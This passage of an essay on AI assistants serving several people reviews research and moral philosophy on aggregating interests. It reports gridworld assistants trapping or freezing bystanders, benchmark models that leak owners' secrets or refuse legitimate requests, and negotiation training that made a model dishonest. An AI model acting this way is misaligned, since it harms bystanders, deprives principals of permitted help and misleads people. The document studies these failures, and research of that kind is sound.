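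The study measures the bystander's control over its surroundings, which researchers call empowerment. The exact quantity is the mutual information between the bystander's actions and its later position, or how much one reveals about the other. If four equally likely moves lead to four different squares, the bystander has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If boxes block every move, all four lead to the same square and it has none. Yang and colleagues look three steps ahead and add up this quantity over a whole run, giving slightly less weight to later moments. Write *J*(random) for the bystander's total when the assistant acts at random, and *J*(trained) for its total with the trained assistant. Bystander disempowerment is then

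*D* = *J*(random) − *J*(trained),

and the trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever *D* is greater than zero.

The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of capability, and trained each assistant on one of two objectives. The first was to maximise the user's empowerment without working out what the user wanted. The second was to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

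| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

More capable assistants did not always cause more harm. The two objectives gave statistically similar results for the two weaker assistants but sharply different results for the two stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The user's empowerment was already calculated as if the bystander would move at random, so an assistant with that objective had less to gain from freezing the bystander.

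The researchers also watched runs from the worst layouts. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner because the user's goal never appeared there. That assistant did nothing to the bystander, but the definition still counts the case because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

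Most of the percentages are hard to interpret on their own. The definition counts even slight drops in empowerment, so an assistant whose small effects on bystanders were good and bad equally often would also score about 50%. The method for generating layouts also started the user in a spot where boxes could trap it, which gave the assistant plenty of reason to rearrange the grid. The 96% figure is too high for such an even split of good and bad effects to explain. The gap between objectives is also informative, because only the assistant's objective changed while the grids stayed the same.

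Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. They tested it on 110 more layouts, in which agents had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached its goals more often, but the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues say that no ground truth determines the right weights. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what actions each of them could take.

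The trial therefore solved part of the problem by no longer having the assistant serve just one person, since an assistant that adds two people's empowerment is using an aggregation rule. The trial also doesn't show how far the results apply outside small grids. The simulated bystander navigates by a fixed method and cannot complain, learn to avoid the assistant, call the police or send an assistant of its own. Real bystanders can do some of these things, but real assistants can also affect people in far more ways than by moving boxes.

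### Loyalty when the other side applies pressure

The simulated assistants were too single-minded, but assistants based on language models can also make the opposite mistake and help the person they are talking to at their owner's expense. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called PrincipalBench, in which an assistant deals with another party whose interests may conflict with its owner's. Li works at Pine AI, whose agents handle phone disputes for customers.

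In one example, the principal is selling a used car for $15,000 and tells the assistant to keep the $12,000 minimum secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the assistant reveals it. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the assistant accepts, adding that the seller seems "pretty motivated". The assistant has leaked a secret, given in to pressure and weakened the seller's position with a hint. The benchmark also covers leaks in documents the assistant drafts and failures to protect a third party's confidences. Its sixth category tests whether the assistant refuses the principal's reasonable requests. Without this category, an assistant could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

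Li and Shi wrote 75 test items and compared 13 models on a core set of 36, using three prompts and five repetitions. AI judges decided whether each conversation had harmed the principal. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, had average harm rates between 5.5% and 19.5%. GLM-4.6's rate was 46%. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B had rates between 53.6% and 75.3%, mainly because they refused legitimate requests. These three refused too much in 67% of conversations and leaked information in only 3%. The nine better models refused too much in 14% and leaked information in 12%. On 24 new items, their leak rate rose to 18%.

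A prompt with seven rules helped some models. The rules included treating the counterparty as a stranger whose claims nobody can verify, and never making an offer at the principal's private limit. In a single run, the prompt cut harm from 25% to 12% for Qwen3-32B. It did not help the three models that already refused too much, and tended to make them worse. It also led assistants to mistake their own principals for opponents. In 9 of 12 conversations designed to provoke this error, the assistant refused its principal's request, such as a request for help drafting the principal's self-review. Labelling each message with its sender reduced this to 3 of 12.

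Li and Shi also trained smaller models to be loyal, but no method they tried kept both leaks and needless refusals low. They argue that this trade-off is a structural limit, but their experiments show only that several current methods run into it, not that every method must. The smaller models' improvement was statistically significant based on one AI judge's scores but not another's. The counterparties were also AI systems, and a skilled human negotiator might find weaknesses they missed.

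The benchmark mostly measures what happens to the principal, so an assistant could score very well on it while treating the buyer badly. Li and Shi cite a case in which training for tougher negotiation seems to have had a similar side effect. Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonesty. Removing that training for Opus 4.8 restored honesty, but left the model easier to scam and worse at negotiating good deals.

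### Whether assistants could bargain their way out

Supporters of separate service can reply that these conflicts last only because bargaining takes so much time and effort. In Krier's version, a delivery truck's assistant receives a price for driving down your street, which your assistant has set high because your child has asthma. The truck's assistant either pays you and your neighbours or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, every assistant immediately lowers its price.

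For example, suppose Ben moves out of the shared home, and Ana and Chloe would each pay £10 to gain one point on the scale used for the house rules. If the rule changes from late parties to quiet after eleven, Ana loses 4 points, worth £40 to her, and Chloe gains 5, worth £50 to her. If the lease permits parties, Chloe's assistant can offer Ana £45 to give them up, and both women gain. If the lease requires quiet after eleven, Ana's assistant can offer at most £40 for permission to hold parties, which is less than the £50 Chloe would need. The home is quiet after eleven under either lease, as Coase's argument implies, and the lease affects only whether Chloe pays Ana.

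Now suppose Chloe is poor and can spare only £2 for each point. Under the lease that permits parties, her assistant can offer at most £10, Ana's asks for at least £40, and the parties continue. Chloe loses as much sleep as before, even though the assistants bargained perfectly. Removing the expense of making deals would still leave people's wishes weighted partly by how much money they have.

Krier acknowledges that a polluter can get away with more in a poor neighbourhood than in a rich one, even where the harm is greater. He answers that the assistants of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand a single price. This would help people who lack bargaining power because they are unorganised, but it would help less if they lack it because they are poor, since a group whose members would each accept very little may also settle for a low total. For matters such as the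 character of a neighbourhood, Krier proposes equal votes regardless of wealth. But then someone has to decide which questions go to a vote and which to the market, and voting needs an aggregation rule.

Holdouts are another difficulty, because if a developer needs every homeowner's consent, any one of them can demand an enormous sum. Krier suggests that homeowners could privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software would turn these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. He argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. This is true for most of the group, but if everyone must agree to the common price, the most reluctant owner can still raise it by exaggerating. Krier would also tax people based on the price they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but require an authority to collect the tax.

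Faster bargaining can also reward whoever refuses to compromise first. Gabriel and colleagues describe Rita, who likes Japanese food, and Robert, who prefers Italian. If Rita's assistant books a sushi restaurant a split second before Robert's can respond and then insists on it, Rita gets her way. Assistants that "commit the fastest and the hardest" would serve their owners best. Robert may come to trust Rita less without realising that her assistant is to blame. The same tactic would be more serious if Rita and Robert were politicians dividing a public budget.

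Binding commitments can also help. If Ana's and Ben's assistants could verify each other's promises, each could commit to restraint in the kitchen on condition that the other did the same, and both owners would get 3. Whether assistants use commitments to cooperate or to coerce depends on the rules they operate under. Shahidi and colleagues warn that even if each person and firm has good reason to adopt an AI agent, the overall result may be poor, especially when agents' actions affect others or one side knows more than the other. The quality of the assistants matters too. An owner whose assistant reveals the lowest price they would accept will do badly against someone with a better assistant, and richer people can probably afford better ones.

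People without an assistant may have no part in the bargaining. In Krier's example, a street is expensive for the truck to use because residents' assistants have announced a price. A street where nobody has an assistant would have no price, even if many children with asthma lived there. Gabriel and colleagues add that if assistants make it easier for their users to arrange meetings with one another, users may begin to favour each other and exclude everyone else. They suggest that governments could legislate for wide access, and note that software is easier to share widely than goods that depend on scarce materials. But even with universal access, a baby next door could not instruct an assistant and would depend on a parent's assistant to ask for quiet.

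## The moral case for weighing each person's claim separately

With separate assistants, Chloe's sleep depends on the lease and on how much she can pay. A single system could instead choose the house rule on its merits, most simply by adding up everyone's utilities. As before, the resulting rule allows parties at any hour. Many moral philosophers reject this reasoning, and some would compare people's claims one at a time.

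### Separate lives and a single total

People often accept a loss now for a larger gain later, as when Ana has a tooth filled. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, apply the same reasoning when the losses and gains fall on different people. The political philosopher John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Ana suffers at the dentist, but she also gets the benefit. If the home system chooses P over Q, Chloe loses 5 points and gets nothing in return, while Ana and Ben gain 4 each.

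Rawls also relied on a general premise, quoted in *Ethics, Personal Identity, and Ideals of the Person* (2020), that the correct principle for regulating anything depends on the nature of that thing. A principle that suits one life may therefore not suit a group. But the fact that people are separate does not settle which principle does. Robert Nozick started from the same fact and reached a very different theory, in which individual rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of a larger total. According to *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory*, he and Rawls disagreed about which aspects of being a person matter morally. Thomas Nagel suggested considering each outcome from every person's point of view and choosing the one least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable.

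Utilitarians have two main replies. The first is that a sacrifice can be justified even if the person who makes it gets nothing back. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts this. In the shared home, every rule leaves somebody worse off than another rule would, so if each resident could veto any uncompensated loss, the home might never have any rules.

The other reply is that values can be traded off without being interchangeable. A doctor with two poisoned patients and enough antidote for one would be missing something important if she felt indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 note and two tens. But a utilitarian can care about each patient for that patient's own sake and still judge that one person's gain outweighs another's loss. An art lover might smother a fire with one painting to save five others and still regret losing that particular painting. Similarly,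 a designer who chose P could regard Chloe's lost sleep as a real loss that Ana's enjoyment does not cancel. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for welfare, but Chloe gets the same house rule whether or not anyone regrets her loss.

### What each person could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known alternative, contractualism, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. This agreement is hypothetical, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by AI systems to actually agree on principles. Each objection must come from one person on their own behalf, so many people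 cannot pool their small complaints. You also cannot reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else more than that principle burdens you.

A simple rule based on this idea is to find the strongest individual complaint against each option, then choose the option where that complaint is weakest. In the shared home, a resident's complaint against a house rule can be measured by how far that rule is from the one the resident likes best.

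| Complaint | Against P | Against Q | Against R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Chloe | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Strongest complaint | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Sum of complaints | 10 | 13 | 20 |

Q wins, because nobody has a complaint of more than 5 against it. The last row shows how close this method is to utilitarianism. The residents' best options are worth 30 points in total, so the sum of complaints against any rule is 30 minus its total utility. The rule with the smallest sum is therefore the one with the greatest total utility, which is P. Both methods also depend on interpersonal comparisons.

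A weakness of this measure is that an option that won't be chosen can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes turning the living room into a nightclub, which Ana values at 18 and the other two at −5. Ana's complaint against Q rises to 12, while the strongest complaint against P is still Chloe's 10, so P now wins. Comparing two rules at a time avoids this problem, because in a move from Q to P, Ana gains 4 and Chloe loses 5 whether or not anyone proposes the nightclub. But with three or more options, comparisons in pairs can form a cycle, where the first option beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

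Under Scanlon's own test, people can object to a principle on grounds other than welfare. The encyclopedia gives the example of a principle that assigns burdens by race. A person could object to the reason for the burden even if a random draw would have imposed the same burden on someone. The test also applies to general principles, which matters when one decision would demand a great deal. In one of Parfit's cases, Grey could give an organ to White and lose a few years of life, while White would gain many more. Comparing only those two losses suggests that Grey must give up the organ. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, replies that under a principle requiring this, White could keep the organ only until someone else needed it more. People have strong reasons to want secure possession of their own bodies, and he thinks these reasons are enough to reject the principle.

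### Whether the numbers count

If a thousand residents shared Ana's preferences and only Chloe wanted quiet, the strongest complaints would be the same as before, so Q would still win. The thousand residents would lose 4,000 points in total to spare Chloe a loss of 5.

The philosopher John Taurek defended a similar disregard for numbers in a much more serious case. In Lawlor's description of it in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, David needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug, while five other people need only a fifth each. David's complaint against being left to die is as strong as any one of theirs. Taurek denied that the numbers in themselves give a reason to save the five, and was inclined to toss a coin so that everyone had an equal chance. The coin toss would save three people on average, while giving the drug to the five would save all five.

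Scanlon first tried to avoid this result with a tie-breaking argument. One of the five could protest that tossing a coin treats the case as one against one, and so ignores that person's presence. Michael Otsuka objected that this does not give any member of the group a stronger personal complaint than David's. Scanlon now accepts the objection. He also says it was a mistake to compare each complaint only with the strongest complaint on the other side, because moral principles should take everyone's reasons into account.

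In his new argument, W, X, Y and Z are stranded on one rock and A, B and C on another as the tide rises, and a rescuer can reach only one rock. W considers a principle that would let the rescuer save the smaller group. Sharing the rock with three other people doesn't make W's own reason to live any stronger. But W has to consider what rejecting the principle would mean for others. A, B and C would die and X, Y and Z would live, so the reasons of those two groups balance. W's own reason is then unopposed, so W can reject the principle. X, Y and Z can each make the same argument.

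The argument works only when everyone has the same amount at stake. A harder case, inspired by Parfit's writing, is a choice between one person suffering agony for a hundred years and a million people suffering it for a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest complaint, by a day, so minimising the strongest complaint would mean letting the million suffer. To avoid this, a contractualist has to say how many lesser harms can balance a greater one. Scanlon says he knows of no satisfactory general account of this.

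His transmitter room case, by contrast, counts against adding up welfare. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes it from the 1998 book. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment at a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but waiting an hour for the match to finish would not make his injury worse. Suppose Jones loses 1,000 units of welfare from an hour of shocks, and each viewer loses a thousandth of a unit from the interruption. A billion viewers would lose a million units in total, so adding up welfare would favor leaving Jones there until the match ends. Most people think he should be rescued immediately.

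Utilitarians can answer that people have little feel for the difference between a million and a billion, so intuitions about such cases are unreliable. Parfit suggested that Jones's claim might be stronger because Jones is so much worse off than the viewers. That would explain why a few million viewers shouldn't outweigh his claim, but if the extra weight is finite, a large enough audience still would.

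Parfit also showed the danger of ignoring small benefits. He considered the principle that giving one person an extra year of life is better than giving any number of others an extra minute. If a community of just over a million people follows this principle once for each person, everyone gains a year. If it had chosen the extra minutes each time, everyone would have gained about a million minutes, or nearly two years. A defender could limit the principle to single choices, but an AI system with millions of users may make the same kind of choice repeatedly.

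### Adding up only the stronger claims

A compromise is to let numbers count only when the claims on each side are close enough in strength. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) motivates this with two examples. Many people think we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but that we should not save a multitude from a very minor harm instead of saving that person. Mann (2026) gives the example of mild headaches, no number of which could outweigh a premature death.

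Tomlin (2017) sets out Voorhoeve's rule in *On Limited Aggregation*. Under this rule, a person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims.

We can apply limited aggregation roughly to the shared home by ignoring how well off the residents are and counting a claim if it is at least half as strong as its strongest competitor. Between P and Q, Chloe has a claim of 5 to quiet, and Ana and Ben each have a claim of 4 to parties. Their claims are relevant and add up to 8, so P wins. If a heart condition raised Chloe's claim to 50, claims of 4 would no longer count, however many party-goers lived there. Limited aggregation would therefore protect Chloe from a serious harm but not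 from her present loss of sleep.

The cut-off can also produce a circle. Tomlin assumes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, and that saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment. Mild impairment, however, is too minor to count against death. So a hundred mild impairments outweigh ten severe ones, and ten severe ones outweigh one death, but one death outweighs the hundred mild impairments. Tomlin thinks that defenders of the view have answered this objection convincingly, and raises a different one about groups whose members face different harms.

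Weights of 95 for death, 10 for severe impairment and 1.1 for mild impairment fit those assumptions. Group A contains one dying person and group B contains ten people facing severe impairment, so B wins by 100 to 95. Suppose ten people facing mild impairment then join each group. Their claims count in A, where they compete with severe impairment, but not in B, where they compete with a death. A's total rises to 106 while B's stays at 100, so A now wins, even though both groups gained identical members.

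One way to avoid this is to compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. None of the mild impairments would then count, and B would still win. But under this rule, a group can lose because a person in greater danger joins it. A hundred people facing mild impairment would win by 110 to 100 against ten facing severe impairment. If a dying person joined the hundred, the mild claims would stop counting, the group's total would fall to 95, and it would lose. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends comparing each claim with those that compete with it, despite Tomlin's objection.

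Joe Horton argues that all such views face a dilemma. On some, a losing group can overtake the winning group even though the winning group gains more and stronger new claims. On others, two groups can each beat a rival group but lose when the two winners are combined and compared with the two losers combined. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that the overtaking problem would be devastating but argues that a limited view can avoid it. Hart thinks the merging problem is unavoidable but tolerable. Designers who use such a view to protect people from serious harm would therefore have to accept that decisions that look right separately may look wrong when combined.

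Scanlon now argues that strength alone does not determine which claims are relevant. The television company may have promised viewers an uninterrupted match, and even charged them for it. Such a promise gives it a reason to schedule routine maintenance when few people are watching. But the promise does not bind the company when Jones is in agony, so the viewers then have no claims based on it to add up. Scanlon concedes that relevance is broadly a moral question, which makes contractualism less powerful as an explanation of morality. It also means an AI system could not find the right cut-off for relevance from utility numbers alone.

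### One person's gamble and the group's total

Risk creates another conflict between individual claims and the total. Suppose a policy gives each of 10,000 people an independent even chance of gaining 12 or losing 10. Each person gains 1 on average. But someone who dislikes risk may still refuse, and the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that refusing can be rational.

In her theory, a risk function *r* changes the weight of the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula set out in Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reduces to

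value = worst outcome + *r*(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome).

A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*². The 50% chance of the better outcome then gets a weight of ¼ instead of ½, and the gamble is worth −10 + ¼ × 22 = −4.5. If all 10,000 people have this attitude, each would refuse the gamble, and their individual values add up to −45,000.

The group's total, by contrast, has an average of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 11 × √10,000 = 1,100. It has about a 95% chance of falling between 7,800 and 12,200, and a loss for the group is almost impossible. Applying the same cautious function to the total gives about 9,380, so a planner who looked only at the total would accept. The two methods would agree if everyone used the same probabilities and treated risk neutrally, with *r*(*p*) = *p*. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up utilities, assumes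 this neutrality toward risk.

Respect for individual risk attitudes supports refusing the gamble. Buchak holds that nobody should choose a gamble that is more than minimally risky for another person without some reason to think that person would take it, and here everyone would turn it down. Mogensen compares imposing it to a core wrong in paternalism, acting for someone's sake while replacing their judgment with your own.

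Mogensen shows how far this principle departs from caring only about outcomes. Afryea and Beom-seok have equal wealth, get the same welfare from any sum of money and are equally cautious about risk. Someone must choose either lottery E or lottery F for them. Each cell gives Afryea's prize first.

| Ticket drawn | Lottery E | Lottery F |
|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | $1m, $0 | $1m, $0 |
| 90–99 | $5m, $1m | $1m, $5m |
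| 100 | $0, $1m | $1m, $0 |

Both prefer F. It gives Afryea $1 million for certain instead of a gamble with a small risk of nothing, and it gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F produce the same pair of prizes, sometimes with the winners swapped. Anyone who cares only about how much welfare results, not who gets it, should be indifferent between E and F. Respecting Afryea's and Beom-seok's attitudes to risk therefore requires a reason beyond producing good outcomes.

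Richard Pettigrew would instead combine people's risk functions into one and apply it to the total. He argues that only the choice of risk function has to be justifiable to the people affected. Mogensen replies that E and F have the same total whichever function the planner uses, so pointing to the total would be a poor answer to two people who both wanted F.

The 10,000 people might accept the policy if they could share the results. Each would then receive about 1 with very little risk, which is worth about 0.94 even to someone this cautious. Sharing works for money but would not work if the losses were injuries.

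### People who might never exist

Adding up each person's own risk-weighted value doesn't work when the choice affects who will exist. Someone who is never born has no level of welfare, so a gamble in which Csaba might not exist has no overall value for Csaba. We can still total the welfare in each outcome, because the total includes only the people who exist in that outcome. But in the previous example, judging a gamble by total welfare meant ignoring everyone's wishes.

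Mogensen considers several solutions. Counting only people who are certain to exist would make risk attitudes almost irrelevant to decisions about the distant future. Another option is to give non-existence a welfare level of zero, but he finds it incredible that someone who does not exist could have any level of welfare.

A more promising idea is to calculate each person's value assuming a particular population exists, add up these values, and then apply the risk function across the possible populations. The following gamble, with three equally likely states, shows the problem with this idea.

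| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | Does not exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | Does not exist |

Each state has a different population, whose lives are worth a total of 4, 10 and 10 respectively. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the gamble is worth 4 + (⅔)² × 6 = 6.67. If state 3 is changed so that Csaba exists and has a life worth 1, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method considers them together. Afryea and Beom-seok then each face an even chance of 10 or 0, worth 2.5, and Csaba's prospect is worth 0.25. These add up to 5.25, and the whole gamble is worth only 4 + (⅔)² × 1.25 = 4.56. The method ranks the gamble lower even though the only change was to add a life worth living. Mogensen knows of no principle that respects individual risk attitudes in a fixed population and also gives acceptable results when the population varies.

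### Before the outcome and after it

Respect for risk attitudes concerns people's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, which philosophers call the *ex ante* standpoint. A contractualist could instead take the *ex post* standpoint and consider the complaints people will have afterwards. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen notes that Scanlon originally took the *ex post* standpoint, from which people compare principles by the outcomes they would foreseeably produce for different individuals.

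For the 10,000, the answer can depend on whether complaints are assessed before or after the outcomes are known. Beforehand, each person has a complaint of 4.5 against the policy. Afterwards, about half have lost 10, but if the group had refused, about half would have missed a gain of 12. Minimising the strongest complaint afterwards therefore favours the policy, as long as missed gains count as much as losses. Judging the policy only by who ends up worst off would favour refusing it, because a loss of 10 is worse than no change.

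With more serious risks, judging afterwards can forbid too much. The encyclopedia describes Bob, who benefits all his life from living in a city with cars and then dies in an accident that was nobody's fault. His complaint is stronger than anyone else's about the inconvenience of a driving ban, so driving would have to be banned. Judging beforehand permits driving, because almost everyone can expect to gain from it. But if everyone faces the same risks and benefits, judging beforehand comes close to adding up expected welfare. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a basic dilemma for contractualists.

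Judging complaints beforehand can also favour the wrong person. In Sophia Reibetanz's example, a hundred people are working in a field that contains an unexploded mine. Z can disarm it but would certainly catch pneumonia. If Z does nothing, one worker will suffer an injury ten times as bad. Beforehand, each worker has only a 1% chance of being injured, so each one's expected loss is a tenth as bad as pneumonia. Z therefore has the strongest complaint and need not help. Afterwards, the injured worker would have a complaint ten times as strong as Z's.

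A proposal in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* could help here. It discounts complaints for objective risk but not for mere ignorance. If the workers' paths are already fixed, one of them is certain to step on the mine, and that worker's complaint would count in full even though nobody knows who it is. If the outcome really were a matter of chance, every worker's complaint would still shrink to 0.1.

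Other cases seem to need both standpoints. Many people would let ambulances speed if that saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would also let a driver brake for a particular pedestrian even if the five patients on board would die as a result. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. Compensation is another reason not to rely on prospects alone. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge only beforehand have trouble explaining what society owes to the victims of useful but risky activities. Bob's family could reasonably ask for compensation even if Bob would have agreed that people should be allowed to drive.

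## Adding up utilities across people

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem doesn't assume that totals matter, so anyone who thinks the home system should not add up the residents' utilities has to reject one of its premises or explain why its conclusion means less than it seems to.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four premises:

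- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The person can compare any two lotteries, ranks them consistently and has no infinitely strong preferences. Under the independence axiom, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two lotteries does not change which one the person prefers.
- The collective ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- The Pareto principle applies to lotteries as well as to certain outcomes. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they rank equally. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it ranks higher.
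- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The collective ranking therefore orders options by a weighted sum of individual utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ, with every weight positive.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that uses very little mathematics, with fruit as the example. Suppose Ana and Ben each get one piece of fruit. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ana's utility for an apple is *a*, and Ben's for a strawberry is *s*. On the collective scale, two bananas have a value of 1 and two coconuts a value of 0. The proof compares two coin tosses to find *x*, the collective value of giving Ana an apple and Ben a strawberry.

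| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ana gets an apple, Ben a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ana gets an apple, Ben a coconut | Ana gets a coconut, Ben a strawberry |

Ana has an even chance of an apple in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Neither has a reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by the Pareto principle the two tosses are equally good. The first toss is worth *x*/2.

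To value the second, let *w* be the collective value of giving Ana a banana and Ben a coconut. If Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ana's preferences matter, and she likes an apple as much as a chance *a* of a banana. An apple for Ana and a coconut for Ben are therefore worth *aw*. Let *v* be the value of giving Ben the banana and Ana the coconut. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ana and a strawberry for Ben are worth *sv*. So *x*/2 = *aw*/2 + *sv*/2, and *x* = *aw* + *sv*, a weighted sum of *a* and *s*.

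The proof requires only that *w* and *v* add up to 1. A collective chooser who set *w* at 0.9 and *v* at 0.1 would nearly always favour Ana and still satisfy every premise.

### Objections to the premises

Real people often fail the first premise. Someone with the cautious attitude to risk that Buchak defends violates the independence axiom, and someone who cannot decide how a lively home compares with a peaceful one violates the requirement that people can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the main methods for learning human preferences, including RLHF, still assume that a utility or reward function represents them well. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add up users' utilities when training language models, but acknowledges that its own utilities cover definite outcomes and not lotteries. The theorem gives less support to adding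 up utilities of this kind, because its proof relies on how people rank lotteries.

The economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only bedroom with a balcony, and it would be worth 1 to either of them. With equal weights, the expected total is 1 whether Ana gets the room, Ben gets it, or they toss a coin for it. A chooser who adds up utilities must be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving Ana the room. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. But preferring the toss violates the independence axiom, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes cannot be better than either.

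Defenders of the axiom usually reply that losing a fair toss is a different outcome from never having had a chance. If Ben minds the difference, his utility already reflects it. This reply preserves the theorem, but a system that applied it would need to know how people feel about the way a decision is made, as well as about who gets the room. The reply also doesn't help if the unfairness matters even when Ben never finds out that he had no chance.

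The two tosses in the proof illustrate an equality-based objection to the Pareto premise. The first toss gives both people something they like or gives both a coconut. The second always gives exactly one of them a coconut. Someone who cares about equality could prefer the first toss, although neither Ana nor Ben does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several philosophers who, for this kind of reason, accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but reject it for lotteries. A chooser who follows them must sometimes pick a lottery that everyone affected considers worse.

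Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, because the theorem adds up utilities and utilitarians want to add up well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, as it might be for people who dislike taking risks with their own well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a total utility of 2√5, or about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other none, the total is √10, or about 3.2. The sum of utilities favours the equal split although total well-being is the same, so it gives priority to people who are worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer that the theorem has more ethical content than Sen allowed. They show that if a utilitarian ranking of riskless options exists independently, anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises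 must use a weighted version of that utilitarian sum.

Even without that answer, the theorem implies that if everyone has the same utility scale, how much a collective chooser should mind inequality depends on how much people should mind risk in their own lives.

### When people hold different beliefs

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that a sum with fixed weights can fail without the fourth premise. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

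Suppose the robot promises to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this bet, and splitting the cake would give each only 20, so both prefer the bet. But a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot keep this promise. If Alice's weight is *r* and Bob's is 1 − *r*, giving Alice everything scores 30*r*, splitting scores 20 and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − *r*). Whatever the colour, Alice gets the whole cake if *r* is above ⅔, Bob gets it if *r* is below ⅓, and they split it if *r* is in between.

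Critch and Russell prove that to satisfy both people's expectations as fully as possible, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot later observes. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, and splitting it scores 10. If Alice and Bob had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and the robot's choices would have matched those from Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

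Critch and Russell hope this arrangement would make shared AI systems more attractive, giving rival nations less reason to race to build their own. However, a person who predicts badly loses influence, even over unrelated matters. The agreement to bet is also spurious, like the two duellists' agreement to fight. Alice and Bob each expect 27, but whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. Splitting the cake would have given them a total of 40 for certain.

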